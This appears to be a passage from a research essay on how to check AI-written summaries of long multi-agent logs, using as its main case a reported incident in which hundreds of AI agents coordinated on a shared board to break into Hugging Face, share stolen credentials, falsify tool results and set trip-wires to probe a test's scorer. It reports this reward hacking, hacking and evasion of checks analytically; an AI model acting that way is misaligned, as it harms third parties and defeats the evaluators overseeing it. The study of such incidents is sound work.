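Research on other kinds of text gives some idea of how hard it is to check summaries automatically. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) compared automatic measures of faithfulness with people's ratings of question answers and conversation summaries, but not of agent transcripts. For question answering, the highest correlation with people's ratings was 0.815, from a language model rating short answers. Most measures did worse on longer answers. Malin and colleagues also note that language models in several earlier studies too often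 classified text as faithful.

For conversation summaries, people rated each point from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Averaging is reasonable for comparing measures, but it can hide one serious error. A summary with nine points rated 5 and one rated 1 would average 4.6, even if the point rated 1 were a false claim that the agents worked together to break into the database.

Short accounts can also get facts wrong without inventing anything. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of hacking challenges, 30% of one model's transcripts contained the stock apology. A different model had the apology in 10% of its transcripts and a policy warning in 31%. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short version for the institute's website, describes one agent that refused in 10% of attempts and "another" that triggered policy warnings in 30%. It leaves out the model that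 refused most often and seems to describe the other model as two. If people wrote the short version, as seems likely, they can lose track of which model did what even when there are only nine. A fair test of AI summaries would therefore compare them with summaries people write from the same log.

### Linking an account to the transcript

*Transect*, which the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs presented in October 2026, is meant to make accounts of long runs easier to check. The software puts an agent's outputs, called turns, on a numbered timeline. Ordinary code adds facts that the log records directly, such as when a person sent a message or the agent launched a helper. Language models then sort the turns into activities from a fixed list. The analysts write this list in advance and include a "none of the above" option.

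Neighbouring turns with the same label form a phase, and a model writes a headline and short summary for each phase. A reader can open a phase to see excerpts from its turns, and can trace a label back to the turns it came from. The report also shows how often repeated judgements agreed, but this covers only the labels, not the wording of the summaries.

Some of the default settings are important for anyone who relies on the result:

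- The model that divides a run into phases sees at most 300 characters of each message and 300 of the agent's reasoning.
- Some turns get a label without any model having read them, because the software fills gaps from neighbouring turns. It records where this happens.
- A helper's label describes what the lead agent told it to do, which may not be what it did.
- If a log contains several attempts at a task, the software analyses the earliest successful one.

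The last setting makes sense for studying how an agent succeeds. Someone investigating a failure would need to change it.

The developers tried Transect on one run, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The lead agent produced 580 outputs and launched helpers 79 times. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the helpers. The developers used a more thorough method than the default. Claude Opus 4.7 read each of the lead agent's outputs in full, with up to three outputs on either side, and assigned it one research activity.

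The model repeated this five times and chose the same activity every time for 474 outputs, or 82%. As the developers point out, this agreement measures repeatability, not accuracy. A model can make the same mistake five times, perhaps especially when judging text written by another copy of itself. To measure accuracy, they would need labels from people who had read the transcript independently.

Only two of the 580 outputs got the label "hypothesising", compared with 56 for "reflecting". The agent may have had few new ideas, or the labels may have missed ideas that came up during other work, because each output could have only one label. The developers therefore call a missing label weak evidence that a behaviour didn't occur. The labels also covered only the lead agent, and both "hypothesising" outputs assigned theoretical work to a helper, so the helpers' transcripts could contain more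 ideas.

Transect was more informative about how the helpers shared work. For example, it showed that a helper was told to fix nine problems from a review of the paper and then opened the review. A reader could then check what the helper changed. But opening a file doesn't show that an agent used it, and the software could not determine the purpose of 558 of the 922 file accesses it found.

### What a link cannot show

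Readers can use links to check what an account includes, but not to find a relevant passage that no scanner flagged. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, someone who followed all 118 links would reject about 100 false cases and confirm 18 real ones, but would miss the other two real cases because no link leads to them. Reading 100 unflagged transcripts at random would give only about a 2% chance of finding at least one of those two.

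Missing two cases out of 20 may not matter when estimating how common password sharing is, but it matters a lot if one of them explains the incident. If the search had missed the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials, an account of the attack could have linked every sentence to a real message and still misled readers about what made the attack possible.

Investigators can estimate how much a scanner misses by planting known cases in the log and counting how many it finds. But planted cases may have telltale wording, as the errors in Who&When Pro did, so a scanner that finds nearly all of them could still miss many of the real ones.

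## Is a shared aim found in the logs or imposed on them?

An account of a log can get every message, name and time right and still be wrong about what the agents were trying to do. Anyone with the log can check that 38148c posted Hugging Face credentials. But a link to a single message can't confirm that "the board wanted to understand the scorer", because that claim is an inference from many messages. Philosophers of history have argued since the 1970s about whether historians who make such inferences are discovering a unity in the events or imposing one.

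### Lists and stories

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Louis Mink wrote that "stories are not lived but told". On his view, events happen one after another, and a meeting becomes the start of a love affair only when someone later tells the story that way.

Mink also noticed that stories can't be combined the way lists can. Anyone can merge two lists of events by sorting them by date, but two stories each have their own main character and starting point, so a combined story needs new ones. A model that has to turn the stories of 1,300 agents into one has this problem, and "the board" is an obvious choice of main character.

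The historian Hayden White went further and argued that historians who turn a record of events into a narrative give it a coherence that real events lack. He discussed the *Annals of Saint Gall*, a medieval list of years with entries such as a hard winter, a flood and the death of a duke. Many years are blank, there is no main character, and no event is shown leading to another. White also argued that the events don't determine the plot. Jules Michelet told the French Revolution as a romance, and Alexis de Tocqueville told it as a tragedy. One could tell the Hugging Face attack as a heist. One could also tell it as a farce, because hundreds of agents could already compute the flags and spent days hiding this from a check that didn't exist.

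The philosopher David Carr replied in 1986 that this gets human action wrong. People carrying out a plan understand what they are doing now as a step towards a goal, so their actions have something like a beginning, middle and end before any historian describes them. Carr thought this could also be true of a community, if its members share an account of what "we" have been through and are trying to do.

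Noël Carroll, another philosopher, objected that White had set the wrong standard for truth. Leaving most things out makes a narrative false only if a true account has to be a complete copy of the past. A list of the people who passed an exam doesn't become false by omitting those who failed. If one event led to another, a story that connects them can be true.

Carr and Carroll seem right about individual agents. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. 38148c took up the search and found some a day later. The log contains both the plan and the result, so nobody had to add the plan afterwards. To say the same about the board, an investigator would have to find an equivalent plan that belonged to the board or infer one from its members' actions, and White's warning matters more for that kind of inference.

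### Motives in moving shapes

People readily infer motives. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a box with a flap like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one, who mostly described the film in geometric terms, described the shapes as living things, usually people, and typical accounts involved fights and chases.

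Heider and Simmel had designed the film to suggest motives, so the students were not simply making them up. But the students needed very little evidence to see a motive. In 1999, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated the experiment with groups of small shapes in place of single ones. When the groups moved in the right way, people were just as likely to describe them as having goals.

Language models learn from human writing and may well have picked up the same habit. Unlike the film, logs often include the agents' written reasons, which makes it harder to invent a motive for a particular agent. But the board has no written reasoning of its own, so anyone looking for its motive has only its members' actions and what they wrote about the board.

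### Omissions, false details and unsupported motives

Summaries can mislead in several ways that need different checks. The sales example included the sentence "the agents worked together to get round the login". If a summary added the false detail that A had tried the database twice, a reader could find the error by checking A's transcript.

Suppose the summary instead left out that C was looking for last year's table layout when it found the password. Every remaining sentence could be true and carry a correct link, so checking the links wouldn't reveal the omission.

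The phrase "worked together to get round the login" also attributes a motive to the agents, which is harder to check than either of these. The same messages fit both a joint plan to break in and a series of small favours. Even someone who had read the entire log might be unable to tell which it was without looking at what the agents wrote about their reasons or how they would have behaved in other circumstances.

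An omission can also lead readers to infer a motive that the log contradicts, even if everything the summary says about actions is true. If the summary doesn't mention that C came across the password by accident, readers will probably assume that C was searching for one.

### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. They studied the 100 agents that joined between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. Analysis agents read the transcripts and labeled each of the 100 with every reason it gave for taking part.

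| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

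The labels add up to 367, or nearly four per agent. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so we can't tell from these counts which mattered more. The investigators relied instead on an analysis agent's estimate of each agent's primary motive. The analysis agent judged this to be information about the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records of runs for roughly 30%.

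That is a clear lead, but it depends on separating two motives that the investigators consider hard to tell apart, because a record of another agent's run could contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. The investigators barely checked the analysis agent's labels. If 15 of the 60 agents it put in the scorer group mainly wanted solutions, the two groups would be equal at 45 each. It is just as possible that some agents in the 30% labeled as wanting solutions sought those records to learn about the scorer, which would make the lead larger.

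The sample also covers only about one in seven of the agents that took part, all of which joined after 38148c had shown how to extract files. It leaves out 38148c itself and the hundreds that joined later that day. The agents that started something may have had different reasons from those that joined once it was working.

Helping others comes last in the table. Wijk and colleagues partly attribute the rush to join to the agents' general inclination to help their peers, but only 21 of the 100 agents gave anything like that as a reason. An agent can have this inclination without mentioning it, and the labels may have missed some cases. Taken at face value, though, the counts suggest that many agents each expected to benefit from the same information.

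The statement "the attack was mainly about the scorer" is therefore acceptable as shorthand for a count of agents, though the count is fairly uncertain. The table doesn't support reading it as a claim that the group had a motive of its own, because nobody asked the analysis agents about that.

### Six accounts of one attack

Other people who wrote about the attack named a different aim, or none. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" acting through a swarm of temporary computing environments. The company's own analysis agents worked out the timeline and the credentials involved from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the disclosure does not state an aim.

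It does mention separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that someone meant to mislead the defenders. But Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts to evade detection by humans and found only rare, weak examples. Some of the apparent decoys may just have been hundreds of agents trying the same thing.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". OpenAI first wrote that "the models" guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions, then that "the model" searched for a way in. The next day, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) described the incident as one model breaking out of its test environment to steal the answers.

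Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions and attributes them to "the agent", which the company's best guess says wanted to "steal the test solutions". The timeline therefore describes about 700 agents as one, with a single point of view. This may be partly because Hugging Face worked from logs it had recovered from a hacked machine that the agents used as a base for the attack. The commands of many agents passing through one machine could easily look like the work of one attacker.

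| Account | Who acted | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An autonomous agent framework | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 21 July | "The models", then "the model" | Test solutions |
| Willison, 22 July | One model | The answers |
| Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier | One agent | Test solutions |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Many agents, or a "collective" | Solutions to the tasks |
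| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 700 agents, or the "board" | Mainly information about the scorer |

The actions alone are compatible with either aim. According to the timeline, the only customer content the attackers reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The attackers could have been trying to steal solutions or to find out how such tests work, since private files from a test could contain both kinds of information.

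Hugging Face had little more than a record of actions, but OpenAI had its agents' written reasoning and still described the aim as finding or stealing solutions. Its technical report treats the incident as a case of "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. In the training runs OpenAI reviewed, reward hacking mostly meant looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. OpenAI may have interpreted the attack as another case of the kind of cheating it saw most often.

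Wijk and colleagues' account is better supported. They looked specifically at why agents joined and point out that many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. An agent that believes this has little reason to look for a solution. OpenAI's own report supports this point. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents could also already compute the flags, so they had less need for a solution than for a disguise.

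Still, all the accounts that state an aim are compatible with a more cautious account, in which the agents wanted credit for tasks they could not complete as intended. A summariser that was unsure about the rest could have reported only that.

The choice of aim also affects whether the attack counts as a success. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". Wijk and colleagues report that, by 13 July, the agents had still not found the general way round the scorer that they were looking for. The agents succeeded if their objective was to get into Hugging Face, but they failed if getting in was a step towards fooling the scorer. In that case, the many agents that gave up other work to help failed too.

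### Evidence that the agents shared a purpose

Some of the evidence for unity is strong. One agent found working email credentials on a machine that the agents had hacked. It considered using them to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, but worried that this would count as social engineering, so it asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". 38148c vetoed the plan, and the agent seems to have dropped it. Nobody could have stopped the agent from sending the email, so the veto apparently worked only because the agent accepted the board's authority.

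In another case, a team had put a modified target program in a shared cache, and agent B was responsible for it. The program disappeared and B did not respond. Its teammate D had a spare copy but hesitated to upload it because only B was supposed to do that. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. This looks a lot like a team with rules that its members care about.

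Wijk and colleagues also looked at whether agents took advantage of one another by working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do research that everyone could use. The researchers did not notice any agents doing this, although some stuck to their own tasks. Agents also set trip-wires that could benefit only others. One such agent had help from half a dozen others, and its trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

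The agents' willingness to risk their own tasks is more ambiguous. Many volunteers considered themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Others, including those the recruiters targeted, had little budget left. One poisoned agent with a lot of budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". When an agent believes it has almost nothing to lose, its willingness to give up its task is weak evidence that it puts the group first.

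Agent 49903, which first proposed the trip-wires, did not think it had lost its chance. It had planned an ambitious trip-wire of its own, but deleted the trip-wire minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. So the agent that started one of the board's main projects left when the project conflicted with the agent's own interests.

### Evidence that they did not

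The rules that D followed carefully often failed elsewhere. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold on shared work. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody did. A third discovered that someone had overwritten its files despite its hold, and wondered whether the culprit was reckless or malicious.

The agents also kept inventing the same things separately. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first, and the practice spread. Similarly, at least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before GSTX did, though it was GSTX's method that the board adopted. Most of the agents were copies of one model with similar problems, so they would often have had the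 same idea without any communication. A reader who overlooks this could easily conclude from the mailboxes all over the board that the group had decided to introduce them.

The attack on Hugging Face was also less planned than the phrase "the board attacked" suggests. PHASEONE had organised much of the earlier work but was not one of the attack's main coordinators. It assigned some work, partly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs. It suspected that this was unlikely, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it had asked found no connection. JAN183411, which coordinated much of the attack, hoped to find records of earlier agents' attempts at its task, reasoning that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration".

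Wijk and colleagues found that such vague hopes were common. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them but expected to come across something useful. A summariser that has to state the attack's purpose in one sentence will tend to make it sound more definite than it was for many of the agents.

The two sets of examples are compatible. Human organisations also have members who ignore instructions and duplicate each other's work. Together, the examples fit a loose alliance of agents with overlapping aims, in which some of the agents had come to treat the board as an authority. Counting examples on each side is not enough to show that the board also had an aim of its own.

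### The word "collective" was already there

The language of group action was already in the logs that the summarisers read. One agent addressed a question about container crashes to the "COLLECTIVE". Others wrote about teams, owners, deadlines and a swarm, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." An account that avoided all such words would omit part of how the agents understood their situation.

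On Carr's view, this might even help make the group real, since a community partly consists of people who share a story about themselves. But what the agents wrote about the group was not always true. PHASEONE10841 had started the board, and when it saw other messages appearing there, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were "a collective". In fact, the other agents had found its messages and copied them. One of the first descriptions of the board as a collective was part of a mistaken account of how the board began.

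The agents were trained to collaborate, as OpenAI's report confirms, and this training may also have encouraged them to write this way. A model trained like that might write about teams and owners as soon as it found other agents, even if they were hardly a team. Wijk and colleagues write only that agents talked "as if" their efforts were highly coordinated.

The word "we" is especially easy to misread because in these transcripts it often refers to a single agent. The poisoned agent that agreed to end its run early wrote that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance". The "oracle" is probably information about the scorer, and "our chance" is the agent's own chance, not the team's. A summariser that took "our" to mean the group would report a conflict between an agent and its team as a statement by the team. It could repeat this mistake thousands of times while quoting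 the log accurately each time.

### When the story outruns the messages

Stories about groups of agents can also go far beyond what the agents did. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous within days. Journalists and commentators described a society of agents that had founded its own religion. David Holtz, a researcher at Columbia University, examined the posts and comments from the first three and a half days. Many messages were about community, but more than nine in ten comments had received no reply, and about a third of the messages were exact copies of a few templates.

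A similar count gives a different picture of the OpenAI agents' board. Wijk and colleagues found that nearly 25,000 of its roughly 63,000 ordinary messages fitted a strict pattern for messages to or from a particular agent, and they think the pattern missed many more. Holtz used a different measure, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But this count suggests that the agents were responding to one another, and it doesn't depend on what they called themselves.

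### An analyst that sees it the agents' way

Wijk and colleagues worry that their analysis agents adopted the viewpoint of the agents they read about, and may have exaggerated how coordinated those agents were. This concern is especially serious for claims about a shared aim, because an analyst that sees things as an agent does will probably also accept the agent's view that it belongs to a team and has the team's permission. This seems to have happened with the disguised change to Hugging Face's code. The analysis agent that gave weight to the board's approval also suggested that, as far as the agent in the logs knew, the code's owner might have approved.

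A smaller example shows how hard such judgements are to check. An agent considered loading some code differently because this would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent explained that, in context, the word referred to software that rejects malicious-looking web content, not to a person who might notice. That may be correct, but the investigators had to rely partly on another AI system's explanation to decide whether the agent meant to deceive people, and readers without the transcript can't check that explanation.

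Running on a model that had taken part in the incident could have helped the analysis agents understand the messages. The agents on the board often understood one another from very little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. But an analyst that thinks like them might also fill gaps the way they did, and take as obvious a plan that the messages don't contain.

The choice of searches could have exaggerated the coordination even if the analysis agents had been impartial. Three of the twelve classifier sweeps looked for large joint projects, team structures and help between agents, while none looked for conflict, duplicated work or agents ignoring one another. Some examples of conflict came from the unreliable open-ended search. The investigators published far more examples of cooperation than of conflict, but they had searched for cooperation much more thoroughly.

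## How could one test a claim about what the system was trying to do?

Searching the logs for conflict as thoroughly as for cooperation would give a fairer picture of how the agents behaved. But "the board was trying to understand the scorer" is also a claim about what the agents would have done in other circumstances, such as if someone had given them the scorer's code, and the log records only what they did. To test the claim, we need to know what it predicts and whether an account of the individual agents would predict the same thing.

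### Patterns that save space

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed a way to decide whether a pattern is real. His examples were small pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. Most of the pictures showed five black bars with some random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If there is little noise, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found it.

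Suppose that 1,000 agents each choose one of eight projects. It takes three bits to pick out one project from eight, so a full list of choices takes 3,000 bits. If 950 of the agents choose the same project, we can name that project, give the number of exceptions, and then say which agents they are and what they chose:

$$3 + 10 + \log_2\binom{1000}{50} + 50\log_2 7 \approx 3 + 10 + 282 + 140 = 435 \text{ bits}.$$

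This is about a seventh as long as the full list. If the agents had spread evenly over the eight projects, this kind of description would take about 3,008 bits, slightly more than the full list.

The Hugging Face attack passes this test. Recording whether each of the 533 agents already on the board joined would take 533 bits, one per agent. Since over 90% joined, saying that all of them joined and listing the exceptions takes at most about 255 bits.

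But agents can fit a short description without having decided anything together. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model never communicate, and each has a 95% chance of choosing the same project when it reads the task. About 50 will choose something else, and the 435-bit description will work just as well. This is a realistic possibility for the attack, since most of the agents were copies of one model.

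The philosopher James McAllister identifies two criteria in Dennett's work for calling a pattern real: economy of description and "projectability", which means that the pattern continues to hold in new cases. Dennett explained projectability in terms of betting. He said that people can get rich by betting on a real pattern, whereas believers in astrology have got rich only by selling it to others.

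He thought that beliefs and desires were real in this sense. One of his examples is a grid of about ten trillion cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, arranged so that the grid plays chess against itself. Someone could predict its next move by calculating the state of every cell over many thousands of steps, but anyone who recognised it as a chess player could predict the move by working out a good one, and would usually be right.

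Unlike the cells in the grid, the agents on the board can have aims of their own. For the grid, the only alternative to treating the whole as a player is an enormous calculation, but the board can also be explained by the aims of its individual agents. "Most of these agents want to fool the scorer" is as short as "the board wants to understand the scorer" and may predict just as well. Either claim is far easier to use than 1,300 transcripts, so ease of use alone doesn't seem to be a reason to treat the board as an agent.

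### When one agent can stand in for many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define collective agency mathematically, based on the idea of predicting a group by treating it as an agent. Their definition does not require the members to share beliefs or intentions, and they do not claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

They start with a single agent. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In its simplest form, their definition counts something as an agent with utility $U$ if its policy $s$ is the best available response in every context $c$:

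$$s(c) \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid s', c\,] \quad \text{for every } c.$$

The context is how everything else works, such as how the scorer checks answers and how other agents behave. The words "for every" make this demanding because they cover contexts that never came up. An agent trying to fool the scorer would have to change its approach if the scorer changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues point out a loophole in the definition. If $U$ gives the same number to every outcome, every policy is equally good, so anything counts as an agent maximising $U$. Describing a stone this way leads to no false predictions, but to no useful ones either. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if some change in context would change its behaviour. This excludes the stone, but a program that acted differently depending on the weather would still count as maximising a constant $U$, so we also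 have to check that the stated aim rules out some behaviour.

Some statements in summaries are too vague to test. "The board was working to advance its goals" fits anything the agents could have done. "The board did whatever helped the collective" is nearly as vague if the writer counts whatever the agents did as help. "The board was trying to find out how the scorer worked" is easier to test because it implies that the agents would have lost interest in Hugging Face if someone had posted the scorer's code. If they had mainly wanted solutions, they would have kept going.

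To move from individuals to groups, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction. They compare a detailed causal model of the members with a simpler model that contains one agent in their place. One translation, $\tau$, turns detailed outcomes $V$ into the simpler model's outcomes $V^*$. Another, $\omega$, turns a change to the members into a change to the simpler model. The simpler model is valid if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

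$$P_{\text{members}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{make change } y\big) = P_{\text{group}}\big(V^* \mid \text{make change } \omega(y)\big).$$

Changing the members and then summarising the result must give the same answer as changing the summary directly. This includes the case where nothing is changed, so the simpler model also has to fit what actually happened.

### An aim that no member has

The main example is the actor-critic system, a common design for AI that learns from rewards. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

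Suppose pressing a left-hand button brings a reward 30% of the time and pressing a right-hand one brings it 80% of the time. A well-trained critic predicts 0.3 and 0.8, and the actor presses the right-hand button. If someone rewires the left-hand button to give a reward 90% of the time, the critic learns to predict 0.9 and the actor switches. A model with a single agent that wants the reward correctly predicts the actor's choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in a simple one-step version with two actions. A system can therefore pursue an aim that none of its parts has, and an account listing only the parts' aims could easily miss it.

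The simpler model contains no critic, so it cannot predict what happens if someone tampers with one. If the critic wrongly predicted a large reward from a button that never gives one, the actor would press that button, and the system would no longer appear to be pursuing the reward. A claim about a collective aim therefore holds only for a certain range of changes, and a careful summary would state that range.

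The reverse can also happen, with members that share an aim but do not form a collective agent. Imagine two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the number shown:

| | Agent B chooses 0 | Agent B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both agents have chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The one-agent model therefore fails to predict that the pair might stay at 0, even though both agents want the same thing. If each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice, both pick 1, and the one-agent model predicts correctly.

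This matters for the board because the best evidence about its aim is a count of agents that each wanted information about the scorer. Even if that count is right, it doesn't show whether the agents would have abandoned a poor joint plan for a better one, though their assignments and vetoes may have helped them do so.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly, that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every member sticks to a fixed policy however the rest of the system changes, and the simpler model keeps all the information that the group acts on. For example, a thousand programs that post the same message whatever happens do not become an agent when someone describes them together. The result probably can't rule out agency for the board, because its agents changed their plans as they learned more. It also doesn't show that the board is an agent, since members that adapt may still not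 form one.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues then measured how well the one-agent model works in a simulation. The simulation has 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with preferences of its own. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate citizens' preferences into countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 others.

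| How each country votes | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments make it best to vote honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

For the method with payments, the one-agent model is mathematically guaranteed to fit exactly, so the remaining error comes from imperfect training. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent is worse than assuming that nothing changes. This may be partly because such noisy results are hard to learn from, but it also makes sense that a country has no steady preferences if a different person may decide each time. As in List and Pettit's voting example, a lot depends on the procedure that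 connects the members.

The table compares treating a country as an agent with assuming that nothing changes. It doesn't include an account of the individual citizens, which would be exact because the researchers wrote the citizens' rules. The simulation therefore shows that treating a country as an agent can lose very little, but it doesn't show that describing only the citizens would miss anything.

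Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. Applying it to the OpenAI incident would require a causal model of how each agent responds to messages and to the scorer, which would be much harder to get than a log.

### Do the agents' moves fit together?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test that needs only a record of what each agent did over time. It looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins match. You can tell whether the lamp is lit if you see both coins, but one coin alone tells you nothing about it. The opposite is redundancy, where several sources provide the same information, as when two people read the same newspaper.

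In the experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona (such as an age, occupation and personality), and 200 in which agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might do.

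One of the scores compares what the group's state reveals about its future with what the agents reveal one at a time:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is how far the total is from the target in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is how much information, in bits, one variable gives about another. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what the agents' guesses give separately. If ten copies always made the same guess, the formula would subtract the same information ten times and the score would be negative or zero. Identical copies therefore do badly on this test, although they do very well on the compression test. But a low score doesn't rule out coordination, because a group can have synergy and a lot of redundancy at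 once.

Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess. Others shifted the agents' guesses in time, so that each agent kept its own habits but no longer lined up with the others.

Pooling the results from hundreds of groups revealed clear signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a statistically significant score at the usual 5% threshold, when about 5% would be expected to by chance. Someone investigating an incident usually has only one group, although its log may be much longer than that of a guessing game.

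By this measure, the evidence for synergy was strongest in the groups with plain instructions, but those groups were poorly coordinated by another measure. How well any three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error was around zero for the plain and persona groups and clearly positive for agents told to think about one another. Synergy can evidently appear without much coordination towards a goal.

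The three sets of groups did not differ significantly in how often they hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both tended to do better. Riedl found broadly similar results with three other capable models, while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

The test can't reveal what a group wants. Riedl gave every agent the same goal and measured how their guesses fitted together. The paper also warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since much simpler systems have it.

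Riedl and Rosas (2026) build on this work in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They review earlier experiments, including the guessing game, and do not test new groups of agents. They stress that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on how an analyst defines the parts, the outcome and the timescale, and that the theory does not determine these choices.

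They also note that a full breakdown becomes unmanageable with six or more parts. An analyst could still examine all 719,400 pairs of the 1,200 agents on the board, but would miss any pattern that appears only when three or more agents are considered together. Riedl and Rosas treat detecting synergy as the lowest of five steps, followed by locating it, identifying its causes, controlling it and predicting it. A score computed from a log is evidence for the lower steps.

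### Predicting what the agents do next

An investigator could test a summary by hiding the last two days of a log. Two AI systems would read the rest of the log, and one would describe the group's aim while the other described the aims of typical agents. Other models would read one account or the other and predict what each of 200 agents did next. The accounts need to have the same number of words, because a longer one has room for more clues. The systems writing them must not see the hidden days, or they will write with hindsight.

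The way agents divide up the work can help separate the collective account from the individualist one. If the group is pursuing an aim efficiently, newcomers should turn to something else once a job has enough volunteers. If many agents are separately seeking the same information, newcomers should keep joining. Many other predictions would not separate the two accounts. Under both, most agents should join a promising attack, and an individualist can explain unselfish agents by saying that each one likes to help.

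Some evidence suggests that the agents crowded onto the same tasks. Wijk and colleagues quote PHASEONE reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts", and hundreds of agents later dropped other work to join the attack on Hugging Face. But PHASEONE was trying to organise the others when it wrote about duplicate efforts, so the agents may have been getting better at coordinating.

Researchers have run parts of this test. Jørgensen and colleagues predicted the effects of changes that their model had not seen, though only for simulated countries. In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues checked whether hypotheses from summaries helped readers recognise behaviour, and most of the hypotheses did not. Nobody seems to have compared a group account with an individual account of the same multi-agent log.

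### Removing a coordinator or cutting the channel

Some questions need an experiment, such as whether A, B and C in the sales example were pursuing access together or C was just doing B a favour. One could run the task again without the password in the set-up note. If the three were pursuing access, they should look for another way in. If C was only helping B, B will probably report that it can't get the figures.

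The investigator could also leave the password where it was and give A the figures at the start. If nobody then tries to log in, the agents were trying to get the figures, not access for its own sake. Rereading the log, however carefully, can't replace these reruns, because the rival claims all fit the log and differ only in what they predict for runs that never took place. The investigator should repeat each version many times, including the original, since a model may act differently on a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

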